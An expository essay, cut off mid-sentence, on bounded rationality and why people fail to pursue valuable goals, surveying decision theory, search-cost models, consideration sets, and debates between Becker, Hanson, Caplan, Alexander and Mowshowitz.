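# Bounded rationality as an explanation for why people fail to pursue obviously valuable goals

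## Why failing to pursue a valuable goal needs explaining

Bounded rationality is decision-making by an agent with limited information, time, memory and computing power. One use of the idea is to explain why people so often fail to do things that would serve their own goals. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the extreme example that he had not patented a cure for cancer the night before. A good enough reasoner could perhaps have worked one out from basic physics and published biology papers, and the patent would have made Armstrong rich and famous. He seems to have failed only because he could not work out the cure, and nobody concludes that he is indifferent to cancer or so shy that he dreads fame.

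The example assumes that existing papers contain enough to derive a cure without further experiments, which nobody knows. But the puzzle behind it is ordinary, because people constantly infer what others want from what they do, and they are often right. If a man has his brother's phone number and plenty of free evenings but hasn't called in six years, he probably doesn't much want to talk to his brother. That inference seems fair, but it seems silly when applied to Armstrong and cancer. The difference lies in what the observer assumes about the other person's reasoning, and stating that assumption exactly requires a few terms from decision theory.

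### Full rationality

An action set is the set of actions an agent chooses from, under some description of the situation. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. For someone who cares only about money and values every euro equally, this gamble is worth €5 on average. If the chance of losing were two thirds, the average would be zero, so this person prefers the first gamble.

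Utility in this sense is a way of writing down an order of preference in numbers, and it need not be anything a person feels. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if someone's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, numbers can be assigned to the outcomes so that the preferred gamble always has the higher expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R.

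Full rationality means choosing the action with the highest expected utility, with unlimited ability to work out which action that is and no time or effort spent doing so. A fully rational agent may lack facts and have to rely on probabilities, but she never fails to see what her facts imply. The "economic man" of the textbooks often also has perfect foresight and complete information about his options, which this definition does not require.

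An agent's policy describes her conduct over more than a single choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a policy as a function that assigns an action to every state the agent might be in. It therefore includes what she would do in situations that never arise, such as if a friend told her tomorrow about a better way of doing things.

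Now suppose a goal is worth G to someone, and some course of action would reach it with probability p at a cost c, which counts effort and whatever else she gives up. Doing nothing is worth zero. If she is fully rational, she acts whenever p × G is greater than c. An observer who sees her do nothing can then conclude that G is at most c divided by p. In the case of the brother, p is close to 1 and c is a few minutes on the telephone, so the conversation is worth no more to the man than those few minutes. (There may be an old quarrel, in which case c is larger than it looks.)

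The same step applies to Armstrong. He supposes that one of the texts he could have typed that evening describes a working cure. He would have lost at most a night's sleep typing it. For that text p is close to 1, so the step implies that he values the end of cancer no more than a night's sleep. The arithmetic is correct, but the step wrongly assumes that he could tell which text to type.

### Logical omniscience

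Philosophers call that assumption logical omniscience. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) gives its general form, in which an agent who knows something knows all its consequences. Real people fall short of this even in school arithmetic. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives the example of checking whether 1591 equals 43 × 37. Anyone who has learned long multiplication already has everything needed to answer this, but most people still need a pencil and a minute to confirm that it does. Finding the two factors from 1591 alone takes longer, though the answer follows just as surely from the same rules.

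The best-known illustration comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, in a 1967 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who has to bet money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with decision theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage thought some departures from the theory "even laudable". He suspected that revising it to allow for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the problem "entirely general" because it concerns logical consequence as such.

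*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a bet of this kind. One option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6 for certain. Standard theory recommends computing the digit, then taking the bet if it is 1 and the sure 0.6 if it is 0. No realistic reasoner can do this. As far as the three researchers know, it is an open question whether anyone could guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than roughly n steps, and no one could carry out 10^100 steps. A limited agent does better to treat the digit as a coin toss, worth 0.5 on average, and take the 0.6.

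Suppose the digit is 1. An observer who knew this and assumed the agent was fully rational would have to conclude that she prefers 0.6 to 1, meaning that she wants less money. This is the same mistake as the one about Armstrong, except that here missing experiments can't be the explanation. The definition of π determines the digit, and the agent lacks only the computation.

It is harder to say what a limited agent should do instead. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell an agent the best way to use, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. Their own standard applies to an agent who faces a long series of decisions. If distant digits of π are unpredictable for her, she must eventually learn to bet on them as she would on a fair coin, but she need not do so from the start.

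Full rationality quickly becomes impossible in familiar settings too, not only in puzzles about π. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports an argument by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak about a person with only 140 independent beliefs who wants to be sure that they are consistent. The number of cases to check has 43 digits, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them. (The encyclopedia describes the cases as pairs of beliefs, but there are only 9,730 pairs. The larger figure matches the number of ways in which 140 beliefs can be true or false together.) Chess is a more direct example of the difficulty of reaching a goal. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a game allow something like 10^24 legal continuations. Although the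 rules are known and the pieces are in plain view, nobody supposes that a player who overlooks a winning move did not want to win.

### Simon's task

In that paper Simon set the task of replacing the "global rationality" of economic man with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms actually have in their environments. The study of bounded rationality grew from this task. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means searching only until an option is good enough. The phrase "bounded rationality" is not in the paper. According to Competition Policy International, a journal that reprinted the paper, the phrase first appeared in Simon's 1957 collection *Models of Man*.

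The limits Simon had in mind are partly measurable. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later work that puts the figure as low as four. A person comparing six flats on five features without pen and paper would have to remember thirty facts, well above either figure.

Writers differ over whether calling a decision boundedly rational implies that it is a good one. In the broad sense, the term covers any decision by a limited agent, good or bad. The AI Alignment Forum page *Bounded Rationality* reserves it for behaviour that is in some sense the best a limited agent can do. The broad sense is the safer starting point because it leaves open whether people use their limited capacities well, which should be decided by evidence rather than by definition.

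### Four reasons for not reaching a goal

Limited reasoning is one of several things that can keep a person from pursuing a goal. Comparing p × G with c helps distinguish four of them.

She may not want the goal enough, so that G is small. *Humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, mentions people who say they want to get fit but only do the activities that offer the most fun and company. They may mainly want fun and company, and care much less about fitness. In that case their reasoning is fine, and their only mistake is in how they describe themselves.

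Or she may lack the means, because no action available to her leads to the goal. A young child cannot run a mile in under four minutes, however much she wants to or how cleverly she plans.

The means may also exist, but the agent may not have found them. In an earlier LessWrong post, *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Salamon (2010) asks why many people go through long training programmes "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. They might not know that a better-paid trade with an equally long training is open to them. Simon's model allows for this by distinguishing the set of all available actions from the smaller set that the agent "considers". The salary case and the cancer case both fit this description, but they differ greatly in degree, because the trainee could find the salary figures in a few hours, whereas no search a human could manage would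 have given Armstrong his cure by morning.

Finally, a person may know how to reach a goal and still not act on that knowledge. Salamon writes that she understands perfectly well that exercise furthers her goals, but that this understanding does not by itself change what drives her behaviour. She has concluded that exercise is worthwhile and still does not do it, so giving her more information about it would not obviously help.

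The line between having no means and not having found them is less firm than the examples suggest. Simon observed that some of what we call an agent's environment may lie inside its own skin. An animal's running speed limits what it can do, and the limits on what it can compute may be constraints of the same kind. On that reading, Armstrong had no means of curing cancer, much as the child has no means of running the mile. But Armstrong's fingers could physically have typed the right words, while no training would get the child round the track in time. Armstrong himself accepts that a model may represent limited reasoning by leaving actions out of the action set, but he denies that this describes people accurately.

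An observer also can't always tell the reasons apart by looking. Another of Salamon's examples is people who type for hours every day with two fingers and never try a typing tutor program. One may not care about speed, another may have a damaged hand, a third may never have thought of typing as something to practise, and a fourth may have had the program for a year without opening it. They all do the same thing on any given afternoon, but their policies may differ. If a colleague mentions the program, the typist who never thought of practising might start that evening, while the news would change little for the others. The reason matters in practice because it determines whether a typist would be best served by a reminder, a course, a different keyboard or being left alone.

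Four views offer different explanations for why people fail to pursue valuable goals. In the rational-actor model, which an article in Works in Progress calls the dominant one in economics and many other disciplines, people choose well given their preferences and constraints, and they leave a goal unpursued because few options are open to them. Another view is that people mostly do not want the things they fail to pursue, or do not want them very much. Resource rationality is the hypothesis that people strike a near-optimal balance between the quality of their decisions and the effort of thinking, so that many missed opportunities were not worth the thought needed to find them. Salamon holds that people do not routinely search for effective means to their goals, and instead act from habit, impulse and convenience.

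## The view that people choose well from a short list of options

In the rational-actor model, a person who doesn't pursue a goal has still chosen well. Either pursuing it would cost her more than it seems to, or the action that would achieve it is not among the options she is choosing from. The economist Gary Becker gives the first explanation in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976). When a firm, worker or household fails to exploit an apparently profitable opportunity, he postulates costs, "monetary or psychic", that cancel the profit and that outside observers may not easily see. He refuses to explain the failure by irrationality or a convenient shift in tastes.

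### Costs that outsiders do not see

Suppose a tenant pays $600 a year more for home insurance than another company would charge her for the same cover, and switching would take two hours. On Becker's principle, switching must cost her at least $600. If she values her time at $30 an hour, the two hours account for $60. The other $540 might come from a loathing of forms or a fear that the cheaper company will dispute her claims, neither of which an observer could learn from the two companies' prices.

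This is a reasonable place to start, because the tenant usually knows more about her own life than the observer does. Becker complains that when economists can't explain a choice, they are too quick to blame the people who made it. When some Broadway theatres set prices at which customers wait a long time for seats, critics say that the owners don't know which prices would earn them the most. Becker suspects that the actual prices do earn the most and that the critics don't understand why. He similarly argues that a heavy smoker may know what cigarettes do to his life expectancy and still find that the extra years aren't worth what he would give up by quitting.

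Becker also doesn't assume that people have complete information. Gathering information takes time and money, so a sensible person stops at some point. Becker expects people to gather more information before buying a house or getting married than before buying a sofa or a loaf of bread. Apparent ignorance or habit may therefore result from a good decision about how much to find out.

### Choosing as if by calculation

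Hardly anyone consciously adds up costs like this, and Becker doesn't claim that they do. He relies on the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that a theory's assumptions need only be "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", and that economists should judge the theory by its predictions. Friedman's example is an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he calculates them with mathematical formulas, using angles he estimates by eye. The player doesn't actually do this, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't somehow reach much the same result.

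Critics have found this too easy. An essay on the economics site Evonomics objects that the analogy tells us nothing about billiard players. Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. An article in Mises Wire, which publishes free-market economists of a different school from Friedman's, complains that he would reject this theory only because its predictions were not accurate enough, not because nobody had ever detected phlogiston.

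Friedman's argument is strongest where practice or competition weeds out bad choices. A billiard player makes thousands of shots and sees within seconds where each ball goes, and those who can't learn from this never become experts. But a person chooses a career only a few times in her life and seldom finds out what the alternatives would have been like. The argument gives much less reason to think that people make such rare, private decisions well, and many failures to pursue valuable goals involve decisions of this kind.

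Defenders of the model also question the evidence against it. In an essay for Econlib, the economist Richard McKenzie argues that people are more predictably rational than behavioural experiments suggest, because experimenters produce irrational choices by tightly constraining what their subjects can do. This is a fair objection to experiments in which people must choose on the spot between a gamble and a sure sum, but it doesn't apply to the two-finger typist, who has had years to learn to touch-type on her own computer.

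### The restricted action set

In this model, A is the set of all actions a person could physically take, and A′ is the smaller set from which she chooses. For each action a, u(a) is its expected utility before costs, and c(a) is the cost of carrying it out, measured on the same scale. She picks the action in A′ with the largest u(a) − c(a).

Suppose an observer sees her choose a when another action, b, seems plainly better. To keep assuming that she chooses well, the observer can raise c(b), as Becker does, until b is no better than a. For the tenant, this means raising the cost of switching from $60 to at least $600. Or the observer can leave b out of A′, so that the tenant chooses only among the companies she has heard of. This is a restricted action set. The agent is fully rational, but the modeller includes only a small part of what she could physically do.

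Leaving b out has the same effect on the predicted choice as giving it a cost that no benefit could outweigh. The two explanations come apart when something changes. If the tenant has weighed up switching and finds it too unpleasant, a saving of $2,000 instead of $600 might persuade her. If she has never heard of the cheaper company, a larger saving makes no difference until somebody tells her about it. Telling her would in turn do little for a tenant who already knew. (The model also has no place for someone who has an option in view and misjudges it, because everyone in it makes the best choice from her list.)

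So far nothing explains why A′ contains the actions it does. If the modeller can choose the list freely, he can account for any choice by listing only the action the person took. The two main explanations for what is on the list are that the person decides how long to keep looking for options, and that she notices options by chance.

### How much a person should search

In 1961 George Stigler published what Becker calls the pioneering paper on costly information. Stigler started from the fact that sellers of the same good charge different prices, which a buyer can discover only by asking around. In his simplest example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller expects to pay $2.50. If he asks two and buys from the cheaper, he pays $3 only when both are expensive, which happens a quarter of the time, so he expects to pay $2.25. The second enquiry saves him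 an average of 25 cents per unit, and a third would save another 12.5 cents. He should keep asking as long as he expects the next enquiry to save more than it costs.

The same reasoning applies to looking for a job. Suppose salary offers are spread evenly between $40,000 and $60,000, and the work of obtaining each offer costs the job seeker $200. The job seeker decides in advance how many offers to collect and then takes the best. The best of n offers is worth 40,000 + 20,000 × n/(n + 1) dollars on average, so the nth offer adds 20,000/(n(n + 1)) dollars to the average for n − 1 offers.

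| Looks | Average best offer | Added by the last look | Best offer minus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $49,800 |
| 2 | $53,333 | $3,333 | $52,933 |
| 3 | $55,000 | $1,667 | $54,400 |
| 5 | $56,667 | $667 | $55,667 |
| 9 | $58,000 | $222 | $56,200 |
| 10 | $58,182 | $182 | $56,182 |

Each look costs $200. The ninth adds $222 but the tenth adds only $182, so she should stop after nine. On average she then misses the highest salary by $2,000, which isn't irrational and is well explained by search costs.

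They have much more trouble explaining someone who takes the first job she finds. Looking at a second job would gain her $3,333 on average, so stopping after one makes sense only if looking at another costs more than that. If she values her time at $30 an hour, looking at each job would have to take about 111 hours.

A real job seeker would probably decide after each offer whether to keep looking. The textbook section *Search* gives the rule for a shopper who pays c for each look at prices spread evenly between a and b, which is to buy at the first price below a + √(2c(b − a)). The equivalent rule for salaries is that the job seeker should accept the first offer above 60,000 − √(2 × 200 × 20,000), or about $57,170. Roughly one offer in seven is that good, so she needs about seven looks on average. After paying for them, she is nearly $1,000 better off on average than if she had committed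 to nine looks in advance, because she can stop early when a good offer comes.

In this version, if her first offer is $45,000, one more look is worth $5,625 on average, so refusing to search would imply that a look costs her at least that much. She would accept any first offer, even one of $40,000, only if each look cost her at least $10,000.

These figures understate the case for searching because they count only one year's salary. If she expects to keep the job for five years, and future pay counts as much as present pay, each look is worth five times as much, so she should make 21. Similarly, the Healthcare Economist blog concludes from Stigler's model that shoppers who buy larger quantities should search for longer. An economist could check either prediction without asking people how much they dislike searching.

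However, a small search cost can sometimes explain why people miss a large gain. Suppose all jobs pay $50,000 except one in a thousand, which pays $100,000, and the only way to identify it is to apply. Each application then adds only $50 on average, so if applying costs $200, the search isn't worth starting, even though some job pays twice as much. Searching is worthwhile only when the average gain from the next option checked exceeds the cost of checking it. Search costs can therefore explain why people miss gains that are small, or large but rare and hard to identify. They don't explain well why people miss gains that are large, common and easy to find. Salamon's trainees, who train for years without first comparing salaries, seem to be missing gains of this last kind, since one published salary table covers many trades.

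A defender can answer that the trainees don't know how much salaries differ. Harstad and Postlewaite (1979), in *Expected Utility-Maximizing Price Search with Learning*, analyse searchers who do not know the spread of prices or wages, and *Price Differences in Almost Competitive Markets* models uncertain buyers who revise their beliefs as they search. If our job seeker wrongly believes that all offers fall between $49,000 and $51,000, she expects the second look to add $333 and the third only $167, so she plans to stop after two. But nine times in ten her first offer will fall outside that range, and she should then reconsider. Such a mistaken belief better explains why some people never start looking than why others look, see wide differences and stop anyway.

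### Options that go unnoticed

In Stigler's model, the list is short because the person has sensibly decided to stop adding to it. In other models, she doesn't decide what goes on the list. The options she thinks about before choosing are called her consideration set. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti (2014) assume that she has a fixed ranking of the options but notices each one only with some probability, independently of the others, and then chooses the best of those she has noticed.

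Write γ(a) for the probability that she notices option a. She chooses a if she notices it and notices nothing better, so the probability of that choice is

p(a) = γ(a) × the product of (1 − γ(b)) over every option b that she ranks above a.

Suppose the tenant is buying insurance for the first time and three companies offer it. If she considered all three, she would prefer Ash to Birch and Birch to Cedar. Ash hardly advertises, so she notices it with probability 0.2. She notices Birch with probability 0.5 and Cedar, whose posters are everywhere, with probability 0.9.

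She buys from Ash whenever she notices it, so p(Ash) = 0.2. She buys from Birch if she notices Birch and misses Ash, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. She buys from Cedar if she notices Cedar and misses the other two, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. In the remaining 4% of cases she notices none of them and goes uninsured.

She is therefore least likely to buy from Ash, the company she likes best. An observer who inferred her preferences from her purchases would rank Ash last, even though she chooses it whenever it is on her short list.

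The model makes testable predictions. If Cedar closes, the probabilities for Ash and Birch should not change, because the tenant bought from Cedar only when she had noticed neither. If Ash closes, Birch should rise from 0.4 to 0.5 and Cedar from 0.36 to 0.45. Under certain conditions, an observer can use such differences to recover her ranking. If a friend's recommendation raises the chance that she notices Ash to 0.9, she should buy from Ash nine times in ten, even though her tastes have not changed and she saves no time or money.

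The assumption of independence can easily fail. A price-comparison website might show Ash and Birch on the same page, so anyone who notices one notices both.

Lasting failures are also hard to explain this way. If the tenant renews every year and has a fresh 20% chance of noticing Ash each time, the chance that she misses it ten years running is only about 11%. If she does miss it for a decade, the modeller needs a reason why. She may never see the advertisements, or she may renew without looking at anything. The 20% may then mean that one tenant in five always notices Ash and the others never do, which would give the same totals in any single year.

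Even where the model fits, it supports less than Becker claims. In the model, the tenant makes the best choice from what she has noticed, but this doesn't establish whether she was sensible to notice so little.

### Whether the view could turn out to be false

Becker recognises the objection that no behaviour could count against the theory if economists may postulate a hidden cost whenever someone passes up a gain. He admits that postulating such costs completes the theory in an "almost tautological" way, and compares it to postulating unobserved uses of energy to preserve the law of conservation of energy. He thinks it is legitimate if the completed theory yields useful predictions.

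Ostapiuk (2026), in *The Unchanging Soul of Neoclassical Economics*, argues that the theory fails by this standard. He uses the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between a research programme's hard core, the assumptions its members never give up, and its protective belt, the hypotheses they adjust when the evidence goes against them. Ostapiuk writes that Becker's hard core includes the assumption that people maximise utility, and that his protective belt consists of the constraints under which they do so. By 1993 Becker counted imperfect memory and limited ability to calculate among these constraints, alongside income and time. If students misjudge the job market and train for badly paid work, a follower of Becker can say that they lacked information, that advertising influenced them or that they care about things other than pay, and can still call their choice the best one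 available.

Recent descriptions of the wider theory are also loose. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, a critic of both this theory and behavioural economics, describes the standard view in *Nudges, preferences and competences* (2025) as the claim that individuals use rational techniques to pick ends that satisfy their private preferences. Hardly any single act could contradict that claim, because an observer sees neither the preferences nor the techniques.

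Becker's best reply is that economists can often measure costs without looking at the choice they want to explain. His example is hybrid corn, which American farmers adopted earlier in some regions than in others. The economist Zvi Griliches explained the pattern in 1957 by differences in profit. Farmers adopted the new seed sooner where weather, soil and other physical conditions made it more profitable. Economists can check this without asking farmers about their feelings, and the explanation would have failed if the seed had spread first where it was least profitable. But the evidence concerns differences between regions, so it doesn't show that any particular farmer switched at the best time.

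Psychic costs are harder to check, but Becker's assumption that preferences are stable helps. If the tenant stays with her insurer because she would give up $540 to avoid the paperwork, she should dislike paperwork as much on other occasions. If she spends an evening on equally tedious forms to claim a $50 refund, that is evidence against the explanation, and the economist shouldn't defend it by calling insurance forms a special case. Another test is to have somebody offer to fill in every form for her. If she still doesn't switch, paperwork was not what stopped her.

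The economist James Buchanan's view of opportunity costs, the value of the alternatives a person gives up, limits this reply. According to the foreword to his *Cost and Choice*, he insisted that these costs exist only in the mind of the person choosing, as imagined alternatives that never come about. An outsider can measure the two hours but not what the tenant imagined doing with them. If he was right, nobody can refute a claim about her costs, but her inaction can't show that switching was a bad bargain for her either, because it is the only evidence of those costs.

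Becker also predicts that people's health, and their spending on it, will rise with their wages, and that high-wage men will marry low-wage women, other things being equal. He considers both predictions consistent with the evidence. Yet successful predictions about groups are weak evidence that individuals choose well. Becker himself argued in a 1962 paper, quoted by the blog Fresh Economic Thinking, that the main evidence for treating households "as if" they were rational equally supports treating them as if they were irrational. If shoppers with $100 each decide at random how many units of a $10 good to buy, they can choose any number from zero to ten and will buy five on average. If the price doubles, they can afford at most five and will buy two and a half on average. Demand falls, as it would among careful shoppers, because they can afford fewer units.

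The view is weakest where the costs seem too small to explain why people missed the gains. *Irrationality, Uncertainty and Dollar Bills Unclaimed on the Sidewalk* discusses why firms that benefited from cutting pollution and saving energy hadn't done so before. The measures may have become profitable only when energy prices rose or new regulations came in, but the essay accepts this as only part of the answer. It is also hard to believe that these were the mistakes of rational people, which cancel out on average, because so many firms erred in the same direction. The essay concludes that people can make systematic errors, particularly about opportunities that are new to them.

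That newness suggests a short list of options. A manager who has never thought of saving energy can't weigh it as an option, so a consideration-set model describes her better than a hidden cost does. But the economist Bryan Caplan remarks, in Bet On It's *Irrationality as the Fountainhead*, that blaming a mistake on lack of information is a polite way of telling people they are wrong, and that flawed thinking can just as well be the cause. A manager who read an engineer's proposal but got the sums wrong would have had the option on her list and still chosen badly.

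## The view that people do not much want what they fail to pursue

A manager who gets the sums wrong still wants lower energy bills. Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, economists at George Mason University, often draw a harsher conclusion when people miss an opportunity. They argue that people say they want X, but don't take some action C that would get them X for little money or effort. Therefore they must value X less than the money or effort C takes, and can't care about it much.

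This is the inference from inaction to a small G, assuming that p is close to 1. It also reverses Becker's method. When the tenant overpays for insurance, Becker would assume that she wants to save money and that switching is more of a burden than it appears. On Hanson and Caplan's argument, switching really does take only two hours, and she doesn't much mind losing $600.

### Clever employees and distant descendants

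Caplan makes this argument in *The Case Against Education* (2018), according to the essayist Zvi Mowshowitz's summary. Employers say they want clever staff and look at school records to find them. Caplan concludes that they don't want clever staff very much, because they could cheaply test applicants' intelligence but seldom do.

Hanson's example is saving for the far future. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, a post on LessWrong, quotes him saying that very distant times are "ridiculously easy to help via investment". A return of 2% a year multiplies a fund by about 10^103 over 12,000 years. Even if there is only one chance in a thousand that the recipients will exist and get the money, as Hanson assumes, each dollar invested yields about 10^100 dollars on average. He asks how anyone who isn't eager to do this can claim to care "the tiniest bit" about people living then. He suspects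 that those who support policies for the far future want to control it more than to enrich it.

Several readers objected that a fund could fail in any year, so a single discount of one in a thousand is far too small. The essayist Gwern Branwen cited an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations fail within a century. At that rate, a fund's chance of lasting 120 centuries is one in 10^240, which is far too low for the returns to make up for it. With a 1% risk each year, the chance of survival is still only about 4 in 10^53, but the returns are so large that each dollar invested would be worth about 10^51 dollars on average. The average gain disappears once the risk exceeds about 2% a year. Hanson's one chance in a thousand amounts to a risk of only about 0.06% a year, while the estimate Branwen cited amounts to about 4.5%. Someone could therefore care a great deal about the far future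 and still refuse to invest because she thinks Branwen's cited estimate is closer to the truth.

Another reader complained that Hanson assumes everybody knows an argument that is mostly his own, and then explains why they don't act on it. That reader became slightly more interested in such investments after reading the argument. The post's author planned to set money aside unless somebody gave a good reason not to. Two people on a philosophical forum are too few to generalize from, but they reacted as one would expect if they already cared about the future and lacked only the idea.

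### Hidden motives

If people don't much want X, it is odd that they do so much in its name. Hanson and Kevin Simler address this in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), arguing that people often act from motives they hide even from themselves. An 80,000 Hours interview with Hanson, *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018), illustrates this with a dying king whose doctors tried one extreme treatment after another. Hanson suspects that, besides acting on any medical beliefs, the doctors wanted to show the king and the public how much they cared. He thinks the same desire explains much of what is perverse in modern medicine, and that people also deceive themselves about why charities and schools exist.

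This is a better argument than one from omission alone because it explains what people do as well as what they neglect. But the doctors also had no treatment that worked and no easy way to find out that theirs didn't. Ignorance and a wish to look devoted would both have led to frantic treatment at the bedside. The two explanations predict different behavior when nobody was watching, since only a doctor who believed in the treatment would bother to give it then.

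Even if Hanson is right about the doctors, they may have badly wanted the king to live. One commenter on Mowshowitz's essay claimed that "they don't care about X" can always be restated as "they care about other things more than they admit". Mowshowitz disagreed, because the first claim is much stronger. Someone who gives to charity partly to impress her friends may still want to help the poor, and might welcome a charity that did both.

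### Caplan's gunpoint test

*The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006) proposes a way to tell people who can't do something from people who don't want to. The paper defends the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who held that mental illness is a myth, using the economist's distinction between preferences and constraints. A paralysed man faces a constraint, because he can't walk. An alcoholic, in Caplan's view, can stop drinking but prefers alcohol to the career and family he may lose.

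In doubtful cases, Caplan asks whether incentives alone would change what the person does. If an alcoholic stops drinking when someone points a gun at him, he could have stopped all along. If he keeps drinking, Caplan thinks stopping was very probably impossible for him. He also cites evidence that milder incentives change behaviour. Studies normally find that people use less of a hard drug when its price rises, and in some psychiatric programmes many heavy drinkers and drug users quit completely in return for moderate payments.

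By this test, many ordinary failures would count as preferences. For example, the two-finger typist who has left the program unopened for a year would surely open it at gunpoint.

In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared Alice, who has depression and attention deficit disorder, with Bob, a marathon-running executive who has the flu. This week both call in sick, can't concentrate and lie in bed, yet Caplan would say that Alice has unusual preferences and that Bob faces a constraint. Caplan replied in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* (2020) that flu affects both preferences and constraints, since it reduces how much he can lift as well as his desire to lift anything. He also insisted that the two "partition logical space", meaning that a person who does something either wanted to do it or had to.

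Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, replied that people with flu are bothered by feeling too ill to work, not by how much they can lift, and that many could work if their lives depended on it. He once had shingles, a viral infection that made him itch terribly, but he would have stopped scratching if held at gunpoint. Caplan's test would therefore classify the infection as a new preference for scratching.

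Alexander suggests separating goals, which a person endorses, from urges, which she would rather be without. In his example, Alice has looked forward for years to her child's wedding, a desire with a strength of 100. A migraine then gives her an urge of strength 200 to stay in her room, so she misses the wedding and is miserable. A threat to shoot her, with a strength of 9,999, would have got her to the ceremony, which shows that she was able to go, but nobody would conclude that she cared little about the wedding. Her c is larger than her G, even though G is large, and an observer who didn't know about the migraine would badly underestimate G.

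Caplan can fairly reply that she wanted to avoid the pain more than she wanted to attend. Revealed preference, a ranking of options inferred from what someone chooses, can establish only that here. It doesn't show that she hardly wanted to attend, which is the kind of conclusion Hanson draws about the far future.

Alexander's *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* (2023) questions whether there is any boundary between preferences and constraints. Alexander normally tires after running five kilometres. He imagines a demon who threatens him with death, and then with worse, until he reaches 7.1 kilometres and can go no further. The last hundred metres he ran were difficult in the same way as the next hundred, which he couldn't run. Yet the test counts his reluctance to run the first hundred as a preference and his failure to run the second as a constraint.

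Kevin Corcoran, a former student of Caplan's who writes for Econlib, says Caplan's test tacitly assumes that whatever a person can do under threat of death, she can do at any time. As a counterexample, he mentions mothers who lifted cars to free their children but couldn't have lifted 500 pounds in a gym the week before. He also complains that Caplan never lets the test count against his view. When somebody accepts death rather than change, Caplan concedes only that the behaviour may have been involuntary.

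### An action nobody has thought of

The test works differently when the person has never thought of the action. Suppose a gunman orders Armstrong to produce a cure for cancer by morning. Armstrong fails, so by this test the cure is out of his reach, and we can't infer anything about what he wants from his failure to patent one. This is right, and Caplan could accept it. In his 2006 paper, he treats very low cognitive ability as a constraint, because people who have it can't get a high score on an intelligence test. When he discusses delusions, he also names the rival to his own explanation, that a person wants the truth but "lacks the cognitive resources to process evidence or detect errors".

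Salamon's trainees are harder to classify. If the gunman orders a trainee to compare salaries before she enrols, she will do it within the hour, which under the test implies that she had preferred not to. But Caplan asked whether behaviour changes "purely by changing his incentives", and the order also gives her information by telling her what to do. By his own standard, then, her compliance proves nothing about her preferences.

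The gunman could instead demand that she find a better-paid career, without telling her how. Fear might make her search until she thought of salary tables. That would show that she could think of them, but not that she had already done so and rejected the idea. A better experiment would be to mention the salary tables without threatening her. If she looks them up that evening, she probably wanted the money all along.

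### Inefficient or indifferent

Mowshowitz makes the general objection in *Inefficient Doesn't Mean Indifferent* (2018). He thinks Hanson and Caplan see people pursue a goal inefficiently and conclude that they don't care about it, when the natural conclusion is that people aren't efficient. Before inferring indifference, an observer would have to know that a better method is available to them, that they have heard of it, that they trust it to work and that it has no serious drawbacks the observer has overlooked. Mowshowitz thinks these conditions are rarely all met except in simple cases such as buying consumer goods. Like Salamon, he denies that people are automatically strategic, and he adds that they seldom do things that other people don't typically do. An employer might really want the cleverest applicants and still not test them, because testing would be slightly awkward and might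 carry unknown risks.

He objects mainly to the reasoning and accepts some of the conclusions. He agrees with Caplan that most employers don't want intelligence beyond a certain minimum, but he doesn't think their failure to use tests proves it.

The thread below the essay contains another example. Hanson had remarked that universities could use prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to find the applicants who would benefit most. He took universities' complete lack of interest as a sign that this isn't their aim. A commenter replied that admissions staff may never have heard of prediction markets, may doubt that they would work, or may dislike letting strangers' bets decide who gets a place. The commenter added that people offer admissions staff dozens of other odd schemes.

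A defender of revealed preference replied that awkwardness and the effort of learning a new method are drawbacks like any others, and that employers who skip the tests find that the social drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Mowshowitz had little objection to this much weaker form of the claim, in which employers want clever staff less than they want to avoid some trouble, which may be considerable.

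In the best reply to Mowshowitz in the thread, a commenter agreed that one employer's failure to test applicants reveals little, but pointed out that intelligence tests have existed for about a century. Over that long a period, people tend to find efficient methods of getting what they want, so if employers still don't use the tests, indifference becomes a much better explanation. The commenter wasn't sure the example was a good one, but Mowshowitz accepted the principle for methods that are well known, cheap, easy to copy and clearly effective.

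### How much inaction reveals

Much of this dispute is about one number, the proportion of people wanting X who would take C. Say that someone wants X if she values it at more than C costs her, and suppose an observer starts out 90% sure that she does. Let q be the probability that a person who wants X would take C, and assume that nobody else would. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that she wants X when she hasn't acted is

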